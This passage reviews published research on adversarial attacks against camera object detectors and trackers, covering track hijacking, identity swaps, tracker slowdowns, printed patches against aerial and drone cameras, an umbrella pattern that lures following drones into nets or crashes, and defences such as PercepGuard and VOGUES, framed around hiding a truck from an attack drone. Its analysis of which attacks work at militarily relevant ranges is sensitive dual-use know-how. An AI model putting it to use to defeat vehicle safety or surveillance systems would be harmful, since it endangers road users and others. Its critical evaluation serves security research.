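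All of these tests were digital, with patterns inserted into recorded video. The figure of nearly 100% also assumes that the pattern has fooled the detector in those three frames. *Towards the Practicality of the Adversarial Attack on Object Tracking* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that the earlier team had not evaluated its method of making patterns. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the attack against the tracker from Baidu's Apollo driving software, where it succeeded in 24.8% of cases with three detectors and 8.3% with a fourth. The pattern often removed the box, left it where it was or produced several boxes.

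Their own version solved much of this problem. Across four detectors and four trackers, it succeeded in 98.1% of digital tests and needed 2.8 frames on average. They then printed patterns about 74 centimetres square, fixed them to the back of a car and filmed 40 videos. The attack pulled the track away in 77.5% of them, succeeding more often in sunlight (85%) than in a parking structure (70%). This is the strongest public evidence that the attack works in the physical world. The team had full knowledge of the detector but did not need to know the tracker's internals.

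A broken track may not cause an accident, since a new one forms 0.2 seconds later at the recommended setting. Ma and colleagues reported a crash or an unnecessary emergency stop in 81.3% of simulated drives. However, they modelled the false track from their videos and fed it into the driving software, so the simulated car's movements did not change how its camera saw the pattern.

### Swapping identities

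A track also carries an identity. If an analyst marks track 7 as hostile, the mark stays with that track even if the tracker later attaches it to a different vehicle. The screen can look normal throughout, with a steady box around each of the two vehicles.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers*, caused two trackers to swap the identities of pedestrians by making small digital changes to videos. The attack starts when two people overlap in the picture. It succeeded for 90% to 96% of the people it could target, using about four altered frames. FairMOT compares people's appearance as well as their position, but it was not clearly more resistant than ByteTrack, which uses position alone.

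In the same tests, simple hiding attacks of up to 20 frames broke 62% to 93% of tracks, far more than the 25% that Jia and colleagues had found. The likely reason is that Lin and colleagues attacked only people who overlapped someone else, so a neighbour's box was often close enough to take over the track. These pedestrian tests are a closer match for a tightly spaced convoy than for a lone truck on a road, which is more like the driving tests.

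A printed pattern can also make a tracker confuse identities. *PapMOT* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a pattern that produces a false box over the real person, so that the tracker may give the person's identity to the false box. The researchers measured success rates only in digital tests. They also demonstrated the attack physically with 50-centimetre boards, and it worked at roughly 0.8 to 4.1 metres. Several of them work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, but they tested two civilian trackers, FairMOT and ByteTrack.

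Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) show in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* that attackers can swap identities through movement alone, without an adversarial pattern. When a person changes speed abruptly beside someone else, the filter's predicted position for each of them can land closer to the other, and the tracker exchanges their identities. The detector can be right in every frame, in which case a per-frame test would give the attack a success rate of zero.

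In simulation, with a computer planning each step, the attack always worked against SORT, a simple tracker whose workings the team fully knew, and in 45% to 93% of trials against five other trackers. When real people tried simplified versions on foot, the success rate ranged from zero to 45%, depending on the tracker and the scene. Part of that success was ordinary tracking error, because identities also changed in up to 20% of cases when two people crossed paths with no attack. A survey by Li and colleagues lists this attack as digital, although the team also filmed real walkers.

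### Trackers that match appearance

Deep OC-SORT and StrongSORT compare appearance, which helped them resist the attack in some of these tests. In the rooftop surveillance scene of Wang, Man and colleagues, the attack's success rate against Deep OC-SORT fell from 45% when the two people wore similar clothes to 22.5% when they wore different ones. Against StrongSORT, the attack succeeded in only one of six settings, at a rate of 15%. Clothing made little difference to trackers that use motion alone. Military vehicles of the same model and colour would probably be as hard to tell apart as people in similar clothes.

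The same defence did little against *ControlLoc*, whose shifted boxes broke StrongSORT's tracks in 97.5% of digital tests. A slightly shifted box still contains much of the same car, so its appearance probably changes too little to prevent the match.

Newer trackers do without the Kalman filter. They learn the whole task in one neural network, which passes a learned description of each object from frame to frame. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them. In videos of dense crowds, the attack by Jia and colleagues lowered the overall score of a tracker called MOTRv2 only from 59.6 to 58.3 out of 100, while a new attack designed for this kind of tracker lowered it to 29.6. In one example, a single altered frame made another tracker, MeMOTR, drop every track, and it did not begin to create new ones until 15 frames later.

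The older attack still considerably degraded some of the other trackers, so a learned design is not a reliable defence even against attackers who know nothing about it. These results are also digital. Bouzidi and colleagues simulated sound and electromagnetic interference with a camera, but did not test it on a real camera and tracker.

### Slowing the tracker down

An attack can also make a tracker too slow to be useful. The tracker compares every track with every box, so 100 tracks and 100 boxes require 10,000 comparisons per frame, and finding the best set of pairs takes more time. False boxes that become tracks remain for up to R frames, so the workload builds up.

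*SlowTrack* (2023) used this weakness to attack self-driving software. According to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), the attack made camera processing 28.4 times slower on average. The simulated car crashed in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. In a separate measurement on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer for robots and vehicles, the average number of tracks rose from about 21 to 1,678. Tracking time rose from 3 to 140 milliseconds per frame, while a camera at 30 frames per second delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds. A standard measure of tracking accuracy fell from 57 to 1, so an operator would probably notice the failure.

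*SlowPerception* (2024) presents a latency attack for the physical world and reports an average delay of 8.3 seconds across several datasets and computers, with 99.6% of it in the tracking stage. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller effects in digital tests on recorded driving video. When the changes to the video were too slight to see, a system using the ByteTrack tracker took at most 1.47 times as long and missed no deadlines. Changes four times as large made that system up to 6.9 times slower and one using the OC-SORT tracker up to 13.5 times slower.

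The detector's own running time stayed within 1% of normal in every case, so even timing the detector would not have revealed the problem. Gu and colleagues also tried limiting the number of boxes that reach the tracker, which largely restored the normal speed but discarded some real detections. In a military system with such a limit, an attacker might use false boxes to keep a real target from reaching the tracker.

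### How military trackers differ

All of these studies used trackers built for cars, pedestrians or general video. No public test has measured any of the attacks on a fielded military tracker. Drones that follow a single target chosen by the pilot often use a different method. For systems that track many objects, four differences could change the results, but their effects can so far only be calculated.

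Radar trackers commonly confirm a track under an M-of-N rule, which requires M detections in N frames, instead of requiring a run of consecutive detections. If a pattern hides the truck in 70% of frames, the chance of six detections in six frames is 0.07%, while the chance of at least three in four is 8.4%. Over a 40-second approach, a tracker using the three-in-four rule would almost certainly confirm the truck. It would also almost certainly confirm a false object that appears in 30% of frames. No public test compares the two rules under attack.

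Some military trackers use multiple hypothesis tracking, which keeps several explanations of the same detections. When a shifted box appears, such a tracker can store one explanation in which the truck swerved and another in which the detector missed the truck and produced a false alarm. When the correct box returns on the old path, the second explanation fits better and the tracker can discard the first. Shifting the box for two or three frames should then do less harm than in the driving tests, as long as the tracker keeps both explanations until the attack ends. But every ambiguous box multiplies the number of explanations, so designers have to limit how many the tracker keeps, and an attacker who creates many false boxes might cause it to drop the correct one. No one has publicly tested either attack on this kind of tracker.

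Matching by overlap is less reliable at long range. At 800 metres, the truck is 15 pixels wide and an offset of 5 pixels reduces the overlap to 50%. At 100 metres, the same offset leaves it at 92%. Ordinary detector errors could break the match at long range, so trackers for small targets often compare the distance between centres and allow a margin based on the filter's uncertainty. If that margin is larger than the truck, an attacker could shift the box by more than the truck's length and the tracker would still accept it. However, at that range a printed pattern probably appears too small in the image to control where the box goes. No public test has shown a printed pattern pulling a track away at hundreds of metres.

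Low frame rates help a hiding attack. Some wide-area surveillance cameras record only about two frames per second, so a deletion time of two seconds is four frames instead of 60. A pattern that works in 90% of independent frames would fool all four about 66% of the time, compared with 0.2% for 60 frames. Keeping R at 60 would let the track run for 30 seconds without a detection, long enough for the truck to travel 210 metres and turn off the road. At 15 metres per second, the truck also moves more than its own length between frames, so its old and new boxes do not overlap. The match then depends entirely on the predicted velocity, which a shifted box corrupts. The published attacks on trackers used video at ordinary frame rates, and none has been publicly tested at two frames per second.

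## Whether the attack works at the range where it matters

A car has to detect a stop sign while it still has room to brake, and a drone has to find its target while it still has room to turn towards it. An attack can have a high average success rate over a whole approach and still fail at those distances.

### How the picture changes during an approach

The pinhole model, a simple description of a camera, relates an object's size in the image to its distance:

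Size in pixels = focal length in pixels × real size / distance

The camera in the truck example has a focal length of about 1,660 pixels. As the drone approaches at 20 metres per second, the truck and a one-metre-wide pattern grow in the image as follows.

| Distance | Time left | Truck (7 m) | Pattern (1 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 m | 40 s | 15 pixels | 2 pixels |
| 400 m | 20 s | 29 pixels | 4 pixels |
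| 200 m | 10 s | 58 pixels | 8 pixels |
| 100 m | 5 s | 116 pixels | 17 pixels |
| 50 m | 2.5 s | 233 pixels | 33 pixels |

Half of the 1,200 frames come from the first 400 metres, where the truck is at most 29 pixels long, and only 75 come from the last 50 metres. At constant speed, the number of frames at a given size is proportional to 1/size², so the camera records 25 times as many frames when the truck is about 20 pixels long as when it is about 100. An average over the whole approach therefore mostly measures how the attack performs when the truck is distant and appears small.

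Many of those distant frames tell the tester nothing. If the detector cannot find even an unmarked truck at 15 pixels, the score credits the pattern with misses that it did not cause. At the other end of the approach, a detection in the last second may come too late for the drone to correct its course. The critical range is what lies between: the distances at which the detector can find the object and the system can still act on the result. For a car that has to stop, the near end is the braking distance:

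Braking distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

A vehicle braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, stops in about 10 metres from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph.

### Stop signs that no car ran

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, a 2023 study led by Ningfei Wang at the University of California, Irvine, tested whether published hiding attacks work within the critical range. The team printed full-size stop signs with patterns from the three attacks later tested on commercial cars, which were developed by Eykholt, Zhao, Jia and their respective colleagues. Pairing the attacks with the detectors they were meant to fool gave five combinations. The researchers stood each sign at the roadside and filmed it with a phone from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They split that distance into nine stretches and calculated a detection rate for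 each from at least 400 frames.

They then fed these rates into a driving simulator. Whenever the simulated car could see the sign, the software randomly kept or dropped the detection, using the rate measured at that distance. The remaining detections went to a Kalman filter tracker, a route planner from Baidu's Apollo and speed controls from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The team ran each condition ten times from different starting positions, at 25, 30 and 35 mph, and counted a violation whenever the car crossed the stop line.

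None of the five attacks caused a violation, whatever its per-frame success rate. That rate was 71.2% for the attack by Eykholt and colleagues on YOLO v2, about 53% for both attacks on YOLO v3, 41% for the one on YOLO v5, and 5.2% for the one on Faster R-CNN.

At 30 mph the car has to start braking about 15 metres from the stop line. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLO v3 still detected the sign with Zhao and colleagues' pattern in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker had created a track before the car had to brake. Most of the pattern's successes came from further away, where a miss did no harm.

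The 71.2% score looks weaker still beside the results for an unaltered sign.

| Distance | YOLO v2 finds the clean sign | YOLO v2 finds the altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The score is the plain average of the miss rates in the nine stretches. In the five stretches beyond 20 metres, YOLO v2 missed the clean sign too. A clean sign scored the same way would have a "success rate" of 66.4%, so the pattern added less than five percentage points. The pattern lowered the detection rate only within 10 metres, where a car travelling at 25 mph can no longer stop in time. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

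### The same attacks, redesigned

The team then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the critical range. Earlier researchers had prepared their patterns for a broad span of apparent sign sizes, without working out which sizes a car sees while it can still stop. The table compares the original and redesigned versions. A dash marks a speed the team left out because the car did not reliably stop even for a clean sign.

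| Attack and detector | Per-frame rate, all distances | Per-frame rate, critical range | Violations at 25, 30 and 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, YOLO v2, original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0%, –, – |
| Redesigned | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100%, –, – |
| Jia and colleagues (2022), YOLO v3, original | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0%, 0%, – |
| Redesigned | 70.4% | 65.6% | 40%, 100%, – |
| Jia and colleagues (2022), YOLO v5, original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
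| Redesigned | 62.3% | 57.4% | 10%, 80%, 100% |

Violations rose from zero to about 70% on average over the six usable cases. The overall per-frame rate would not have predicted this increase. The original attack on YOLO v2 and the redesigned one on YOLO v3 had almost the same overall rate, 71.2% and 70.4%, but the first never made the car run the sign, while the second did so in every run at 30 mph. Their rates within the critical range differed much more, at 33.1% and 65.6%.

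The outcome of the redesigned attack on YOLO v5 also depended heavily on the car's speed. At 35 mph, the car has to detect the sign before it is about 20 metres away. The pattern worked in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 metres, and the car always ran the sign. At 25 mph, the car can detect the sign as late as about 10 metres away and still stop. The same pattern worked in only 4% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, so the car always stopped. The 10% in the table comes from another variant that the team made for this case.

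The omitted speeds weaken the original finding a little. The study's first results list no violations for clean signs at any of the three speeds, which is hard to reconcile with the later omissions. But the detection rates support the omissions. YOLO v2 found the clean sign in only 31% of frames between 15 and 20 metres and in none beyond that, so a car that needs 15 metres to stop would often have run the sign even without an attack. The claim that the best-scoring attack had no effect on the car therefore depends on the ten runs at 25 mph.

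### Trackers, brakes and pedestrians

The researchers also varied the tracker settings and the braking strength for the attack on YOLO v5 at 35 mph. The tracker settings were H = 4 with R = 6, as in Apollo; H = 3 with R = 5, as in Autoware.AI, another open-source driving system; and H = 4 with R = 40, from a research paper. The original attack failed at all three settings with hard braking, but caused violations in 20% to 50% of runs with gentler braking at 3.4 metres per second squared. The redesigned attack succeeded in at least 90% of runs at every setting.

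How hard the car braked mattered more than the tracker. A car that brakes gently from 35 mph needs about 36 metres to stop instead of 20, which moves the critical range out to distances where the pattern works better. But YOLO v5 detected even the clean sign in only 52% of frames between 30 and 35 metres and 25% between 35 and 40 metres. The team did not report clean-sign runs with gentle braking, so the pattern may not have caused all of those violations.

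Raising R to 40 did not help the car. At 35 mph, the car covers the distance from 45 metres to the hard-braking point in 1.6 seconds, or 32 frames at 20 frames per second. With R at 40, a track created early in the approach would have outlasted those frames, so the redesigned attack must have prevented the track from forming at all. Preventing a track takes a much lower per-frame rate than erasing one.

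The result for pedestrians was different. The team digitally added a published T-shirt pattern to real video of a person and simulated the drive in the same way. The unmodified pattern led to collisions in about 47% of runs on average, ranging from none with YOLO v3 or v5 at 25 mph to all with YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph. A redesigned version raised that average to about 82%. Against YOLO v2, the original pattern already worked at the distances that mattered, succeeding in 86% of frames between 15 and 20 metres and 96% between 20 and 25 metres. The stop-sign result is therefore evidence about particular patterns and speeds, and it does not justify dismissing every attack tested only on single frames.

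### How far to trust the simulation

The simulator treated frames as independent, although real failures come in runs. The effect of this assumption can be estimated for the redesigned attack on YOLO v5 at 30 mph, which worked in 47.2% of frames between 20 and 15 metres. At 20 frames per second, the car's camera captures about seven frames in that stretch. If the tracker needs four detections in a row (H = 4) and frames are independent, it has about a 19% chance of getting them, so the sign goes untracked in about 81% of approaches. That is close to the 80% violation rate in the simulation. If all seven frames succeeded or failed together, the sign would go untracked in 47% of approaches. Assuming independence therefore favours the attacker here, because scattered misses interrupt the run of detections that the tracker needs.

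The same arithmetic gives the original attack on YOLO v3 a roughly 10% to 15% chance of causing a violation at 30 mph. The simulation recorded no violations in ten runs, but that is too few runs to distinguish such a rate from zero. Even if the true violation rate were 25%, about one in 18 sets of ten runs would have no violations.

The study also combined phone footage with a simulated car, so the footage did not change when the car braked. Each detection rate applied to a whole five-metre stretch on a sunny day. The researchers had full knowledge of the detectors they attacked, and they acknowledged that the effect on a real self-driving car remains unclear. They also recreated two of the three attacks because the original code was not available. The 5.2% result against Faster R-CNN probably reflects a mismatch between their copy of the detector and the one Zhao and colleagues used, so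 the attack's failure in the simulator is weak evidence.

Later tests on commercial cars also found that most hiding attacks failed. These tests are not fully independent of the earlier study, because both appear in the same doctoral thesis, *Novel Vulnerability Discoveries, Measurements, and Attack Designs for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Wang, 2024).

### Printed patterns seen from above

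Military cameras often view vehicles from above and from much further away than a car's camera views a sign. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) studied patterns for hiding aircraft, in a project that included the Dutch defence ministry. The researchers added patches digitally to satellite and aerial images. A patch a tenth as wide and a tenth as high as the box around the aircraft cut YOLO v2's average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, to 37.8%, compared with 94.0% for a random-noise patch of the same size. The researchers expected a printed patch to work similarly but had not tested one.

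In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put patches on or around three cars and filmed them from a tenth-floor balcony at 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres. The attack reduced the confidence of a YOLO v3 detector to between 20% and 75% of its normal level, depending on the car, the light and the position of the patch. A car that normally scores 90% would average 18% in the best case for the attacker, below a typical detection threshold, and 67% in the worst, well above it. At 60 metres, confidence ranged from 21% of normal for a blue car in shade to 75% for a white car in sunlight.

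Printed patches failed in a test by researchers at RAND, an American research institute, and Georgetown University. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fixed patches 1.2 metres square to a Jeep, laid others on the ground, and filmed 22 sequences in the Californian desert, mostly from about 120 metres up. They ran four versions of Faster R-CNN on the footage and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. The same kind of patch did work when they inserted it digitally into the desert images, and printed copies caused false detections in close-up phone pictures.

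Scale is the most likely cause. In a digital example, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. A drone flying towards the Jeep at 20 metres per second would close from 112 to 100 metres in 0.6 seconds, changing the patch's apparent size by about the same factor. The digital patches were 160 or 320 pixels wide, while a 1.2-metre patch viewed from 120 metres through the camera in the truck example would be about 17 pixels wide.

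The two field tests contradict each other less than they seem to, because their conditions differed. Du and colleagues filmed from half the height used in the other test, or lower, and made their patterns using pictures of the same street and car park, taken from the same heights. Hartnett and colleagues, at RAND, made theirs from existing image collections that only partly resembled the test conditions, although one showed a different vehicle in the Californian desert. They prepared only one patch for changes in size. They also hadn't optimised any of their detectors for the site, and the one trained on satellite images performed badly even without an attack. The RAND result shows how easily a pattern can fail outside the conditions it was made for, but an attacker who knew the drone's usual height could do better.

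### Newer tests

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) report new digital tests in which strips around a car lowered YOLO v3's confidence by 85.5% and a roof patch lowered it by 72.6%. Their printed-patch scores and frame counts are those of Du and colleagues, whom they credit for the scores, so they do not add a second field test. In those earlier measurements, unlike in the digital tests, roof patches generally worked better than strips.

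The most detailed measurements by height come from Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They simulated a two-metre decal on the roofs of three vehicles, using only colours their own printer could reproduce. Their main target was a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. They counted only vehicles the model had found in the clean image, which avoids the flaw in the 71.2% stop-sign score.

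When the camera was almost directly above the vehicle, the attack succeeded in 69.1% of cases at 19 to 30 metres, 18.2% at 30 to 40 metres, 6.7% at 40 to 50 metres and 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, the success rate fell from 28.9% when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. The decal had little effect on detectors, four of which missed 3% to 5% of vehicles with this decal and 1% to 5% with an ordinary decal of the same size.

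Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to these heights. The decal failed in all 21 pairs of pictures within the simulated range. They calculated that the true success rate could be as high as 13.3%, which does not rule out the 12.1% they cite from the simulation. The uncertainty may be larger, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If pictures from one position always gave the same result, the upper limit would be about 35%. The researchers also warn against applying the result to full-size vehicles outdoors.

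Patterns that cover a whole vehicle occupy more pixels in the image and remain visible from the side. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes tests on 1:24 scale model cars at several angles and distances. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that its patterns transfer to the physical world, but leaves filming real vehicles from several viewpoints to future work. *VFACamou* (2026) applies a similar idea to clothing, to hide soldiers from reconnaissance drones whose movement keeps changing the scale and viewing angle.

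All of these tests scored detections, confidence or labelled pixels in individual images. Du and colleagues plotted confidence frame by frame for the car park, which would show how long each gap lasted, but they reported averages and did not connect a tracker. The review *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) proposes an evaluation scheme that includes changes in distance and measures of tracking. One physical test, *FlyTrap* (2025), did go beyond single frames. It used a patterned umbrella against commercial drones that follow a target.

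### The critical range for a drone

The altitude results allow a rough estimate for the truck. In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, the two-metre decal was about 47 to 75 pixels wide at the heights where it usually worked, and 23 to 28 pixels wide where it almost never did. With the camera in the truck example, the decal would be the larger size at about 45 to 70 metres and the smaller size at about 120 to 145 metres. If only pixel width mattered, the decal would start to work reliably only in the last three or four seconds of the approach.

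By then the drone would usually have a track, and its operator would have approved the target. If confirming the track takes 0.2 seconds, the operator's decision five seconds and the final turn two seconds, the detector has to find the truck at least 144 metres away, where the decal is 23 pixels wide. The viewing angle also makes the attack harder, because a drone 800 metres from the truck and 100 metres above it looks from about 83 degrees off vertical and sees a decal on the roof almost edge-on.

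This estimate comes from one decal and a segmentation model, and the redesigned stop signs suggest that such limits are not fixed. A zoom lens also changes the distances. CSIS reported an average recognition range of one kilometre for Ukrainian drones. At that range, a one-metre pattern would be less than two pixels wide in the example camera's image. A lens with ten times the focal length would make it 17 pixels wide, the same as with the ordinary lens at 100 metres.

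When a surveillance drone circles at a constant distance, the truck stays about the same size in its images, so a pattern that works at that size may keep working for as long as the light and viewing angle allow. The fixed-height tests by Du and colleagues are closer to this case than to an attack drone's approach. When a drone closes in, the truck's apparent size doubles each time the distance halves, and the pattern has to work at each new size until the drone can no longer change course.

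## Drones that follow a target, and checks for implausible motion

A drone that follows one person or vehicle needs to track only that target, not everything in view. Someone chooses the target once, and the software then finds it again in every new frame. The drone steers by the result, which affects what the camera records next. A test on recorded video leaves out this effect, because the camera in the recording moves the same way whether the attack works or not.

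### How a box steers a drone

Following one target through a video is called single-object tracking. The operator draws a box around the target, or a detector supplies one, and the software stores that part of the image as a template. In each later frame, a neural network compares the template with a search area around the target's last position. The network proposes several boxes, each with a confidence score, and the software keeps the highest-scoring one.

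Most such trackers assume that a target moves only a little between frames. *Banshee* (2026) explains that the KCF tracker searches only a region based on the target's last position. Another tracker, SiamRPN, also lowers the scores of boxes that are far from the centre of that region or very different in size from the previous box. These rules stop the tracker from jumping to a similar object across the street, but they also make some mistakes hard to undo. Once the tracker has settled on the wrong box, the real target may be outside the search region. *Banshee* describes an attack that uses sound to disturb the motorised mount that steadies a camera. This shifts the target away from its previous position in the frame, and the tracker can switch to a neighbouring object.

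A following drone uses the box in two ways. It turns, climbs or slides sideways to keep the box in the centre of the frame, and it flies forwards or backwards to keep the box at its original size. Box size stands in for distance, which a single camera does not measure. Suppose a person 12 metres away has a box 240 pixels tall, and the tracker reports only 120 pixels. The software treats the person as 24 metres away and flies the drone forward. If the tracker keeps halving the box, the drone stops when the reported height is back at 240 pixels, which happens at a true distance of 6 metres. In general:

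Final distance = starting distance × (reported box length / true box length)

An attack on this rule can work without a long unbroken run of successes. If the attack makes the tracker halve the box length in every second frame and the drone responds to the average, the average reported length is 75% of the true length, and the drone settles at 9 metres. A hiding attack that also succeeds in half the frames would almost never erase a track if the tracker deletes tracks only after two seconds without a detection.

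### An umbrella that draws drones in

*FlyTrap*, by a team at the University of California, Irvine, tested patterns printed on an umbrella against drones that follow a person. The patterns make the tracker shrink its box from the whole person to a small part of the umbrella. The aim was to bring the drone close enough to capture it with a net gun, attack its sensors at short range, or cause a collision.

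The team first filmed four people from the air at several outdoor sites and added the patterns to the footage digitally. A frame counted as a success only if the tracker's box lay inside the umbrella, was small enough, and had a high enough confidence score for a drone to act on it. The team averaged the results over many size and confidence limits. Patterns made with full knowledge of the tracker scored 53.6% on average across four openly available trackers, ranging from 35.6% for the most resistant to 78.7% for MixFormer. Umbrellas with a photograph of the tracked person scored 36.0%. In scenes where both the person and the place were new, the patterns' average fell to 34.0%.

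For the physical tests, the team ordered printed umbrellas and built its own drone. An experimenter carried the drone towards the umbrella, rather than flying it, until the tracked box returned to its original size. Each condition had seven runs, with starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. The team also flew three commercial drones ten times each, without knowing anything about their trackers. The table shows how often each drone ended up within a given distance of the umbrella. A dash means the drone started closer than that distance.

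| Drone | Start | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team's own, carried, patterns designed for the whole approach | 6–12 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Team's own, carried, simpler patterns | 6–12 m | 100% | 86–100% | 0% |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro, flown | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo, flown | About 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1, flown | About 2 m | – | – | 80% |

Some of the runs started closer than 9 metres, so the 100% figures for that distance are weaker evidence than they seem. If the seven starting points were a metre apart, four already met the condition. The last column is better evidence, because bringing a drone from 12 metres to half a metre requires the tracker to report a box one twenty-fourth of the true length. A simple pattern that always draws the box to the same feature, one half the umbrella's length, would leave the drone at about 6 metres.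 The patterns designed for the whole approach made the box shrink further as the camera came closer, and brought the drone within half a metre in all seven runs against each of two trackers.

The team carried the drone instead of flying it, so the tests left out its momentum, its tilt and any delay in its response. The 100% success rate therefore reflects the tracker and the distance rule, and is weak evidence of how the attack would work in flight. Seven successes in seven runs is also compatible with a true success rate of about 65%. The team tested on the same person and in the same place it had filmed to make the patterns.

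The commercial flights are more convincing evidence of a real effect. A plain black umbrella caused no reaction from any of the three drones in ten repeated tests, so covering the person was not enough to cause one. During one flight, the Mini 4 Pro's controller showed the tracking box shrinking onto the pattern while the drone descended at 2.5 metres per second and moved forward at 5. The success rates are uncertain, because six successes in ten flights is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Only one of the umbrella patterns worked on these drones. The team suspects that the two lighter models crashed because they lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on the tracker's state.

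### Why the score on single frames looked modest

The team had no access to the commercial trackers, so its best forecast of how a pattern would perform on them came from how well it transferred between the four open trackers. The pattern that later worked on all three drones had the best transfer score, but that score averaged only 18.2%. In flight, the umbrella succeeded more often than might be expected from that score. It brought the Mini 4 Pro within net-gun range in six of ten flights and caused crashes in six and eight of ten flights with the other two drones.

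Part of the difference arises because the score averages over many size limits, including some far stricter than an attacker needs. A pattern that always shrank the box to half the umbrella's area would pass the lenient limits and fail the strict ones, scoring about 50%, yet it would pull the drone in every time. Halving the box's area reduces its length to 71%, so if the umbrella and the person are about the same size, the drone would stop at 8.5 metres instead of 12, within the 9-metre range of the net gun. *FlyTrap* puts the resulting distance at half the original, which would be correct if the box's length halved.

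Averaging over several trackers also hides the combinations that work. A pattern may transfer well to one tracker and hardly at all to two others, and a commercial drone's tracker may resemble the first. The attacker can try several patterns and keep the best. The flight results come from a pattern selected this way, since the other umbrellas failed, so they do not measure the success rate of a typical pattern.

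Feedback adds to the effect. The tracker sets the size of its next search area from its last box, so once the box has shrunk onto the pattern, the rest of the person may fall outside it. As the drone then flies closer, the pattern covers more pixels. When the team filmed its umbrellas with a phone from different distances, the patterns designed for the drone's whole approach shrank the box more at close range. Each success can make the next one more likely, which a frame-by-frame score does not measure.

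Later correct frames also cannot undo a collision. The two lighter drones started about 2 metres from the person, and a flight counted as a crash once they had covered 1.5 metres. At 5 metres per second that takes 0.3 seconds, or nine frames at 30 frames per second. The simpler patterns never brought the carried drone within half a metre, but one of them made both light drones crash in most flights. The light drones' shorter starting distance explains part of this difference, and their momentum may explain more.

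The patterns worked well up to 20 metres, which is about as far as these consumer drones can follow a person, and some still worked at 30 or 40 metres in footage from a phone with a 4K camera. *FlyTrap* mentions police drones with a 65-times zoom that can follow a vehicle from 4.8 kilometres away, far beyond the distances tested. In simulation, the patterns tolerated a pointing error of about 10 degrees but became much less effective at 30 degrees. The people under the umbrellas were researchers who knew where the drone was and when the test would start.

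### Three ways to check for implausible behaviour

A false bounding box has to move and change size, so a defender can look for implausible changes. Three published checks do this, each using different evidence.

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, a defense designed to catch false labels. The bounding box around a person is usually taller and narrower than the one around a car, and it moves differently across the image. PercepGuard feeds the sequence of boxes, without the image, to a second neural network that predicts the type of object. If the prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. It needs about five frames, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. On recorded driving video, it gave false alarms for 5% of objects and caught more than 99% of attacks that made the detector label a car as a person.

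Those attackers did not know about the check. When Man and colleagues simulated an adaptive attack that also made the car's box tall and narrow, detection fell to 85.7% for the largest patches. To counter this, they gave PercepGuard the vehicle's own speed and its speed relative to other objects. If a car is travelling at 30 mph and the "person" in front of it stays the same size, that person must also be moving at 30 mph. With this data, PercepGuard detected 99.4% of adaptive attacks in simulated driving. The 85.7% came from real video, however, so the gain may not be due to the speed data alone. Detection fell to 85.3% when the attacker could also falsify the speed sensor.

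PercepGuard did worse in later tests by other teams. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) describes a rival defence and reports that PercepGuard had an F1 score of 0.781 in a comparison on 147 attacked sequences. The F1 score reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. PercepGuard's original rates would give about 0.97 on equal numbers of attacked and normal sequences. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes. That attack shifted the boxes slightly and did not change the labels, so the movement still looked right for the object.

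VOGUES, by Muller, Man and colleagues (2024), is designed to detect attacks on the tracker as well as the detector. A separate model identifies the parts of each object, such as a person's head and limbs or a vehicle's wheels and bumpers, and the software draws a box around each set of parts. Each tracked box must overlap with exactly one of these boxes, and vice versa. An attack that drags a tracked box off a pedestrian breaks this match, because the box no longer overlaps with the pedestrian's parts. Another network then checks whether the parts move naturally from frame to frame.

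Muller and colleagues reported that VOGUES detected 99.5% of digital attacks and about 94% of physical ones when the attackers were unaware of it, with false alarms in 3.3% of cases. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much an adaptive attack would have to change the image. The abstract gives 30 times the usual strength, while the introduction gives 49.9% above it. VOGUES cannot detect appearing attacks, because a realistic image of a person has realistic limbs.

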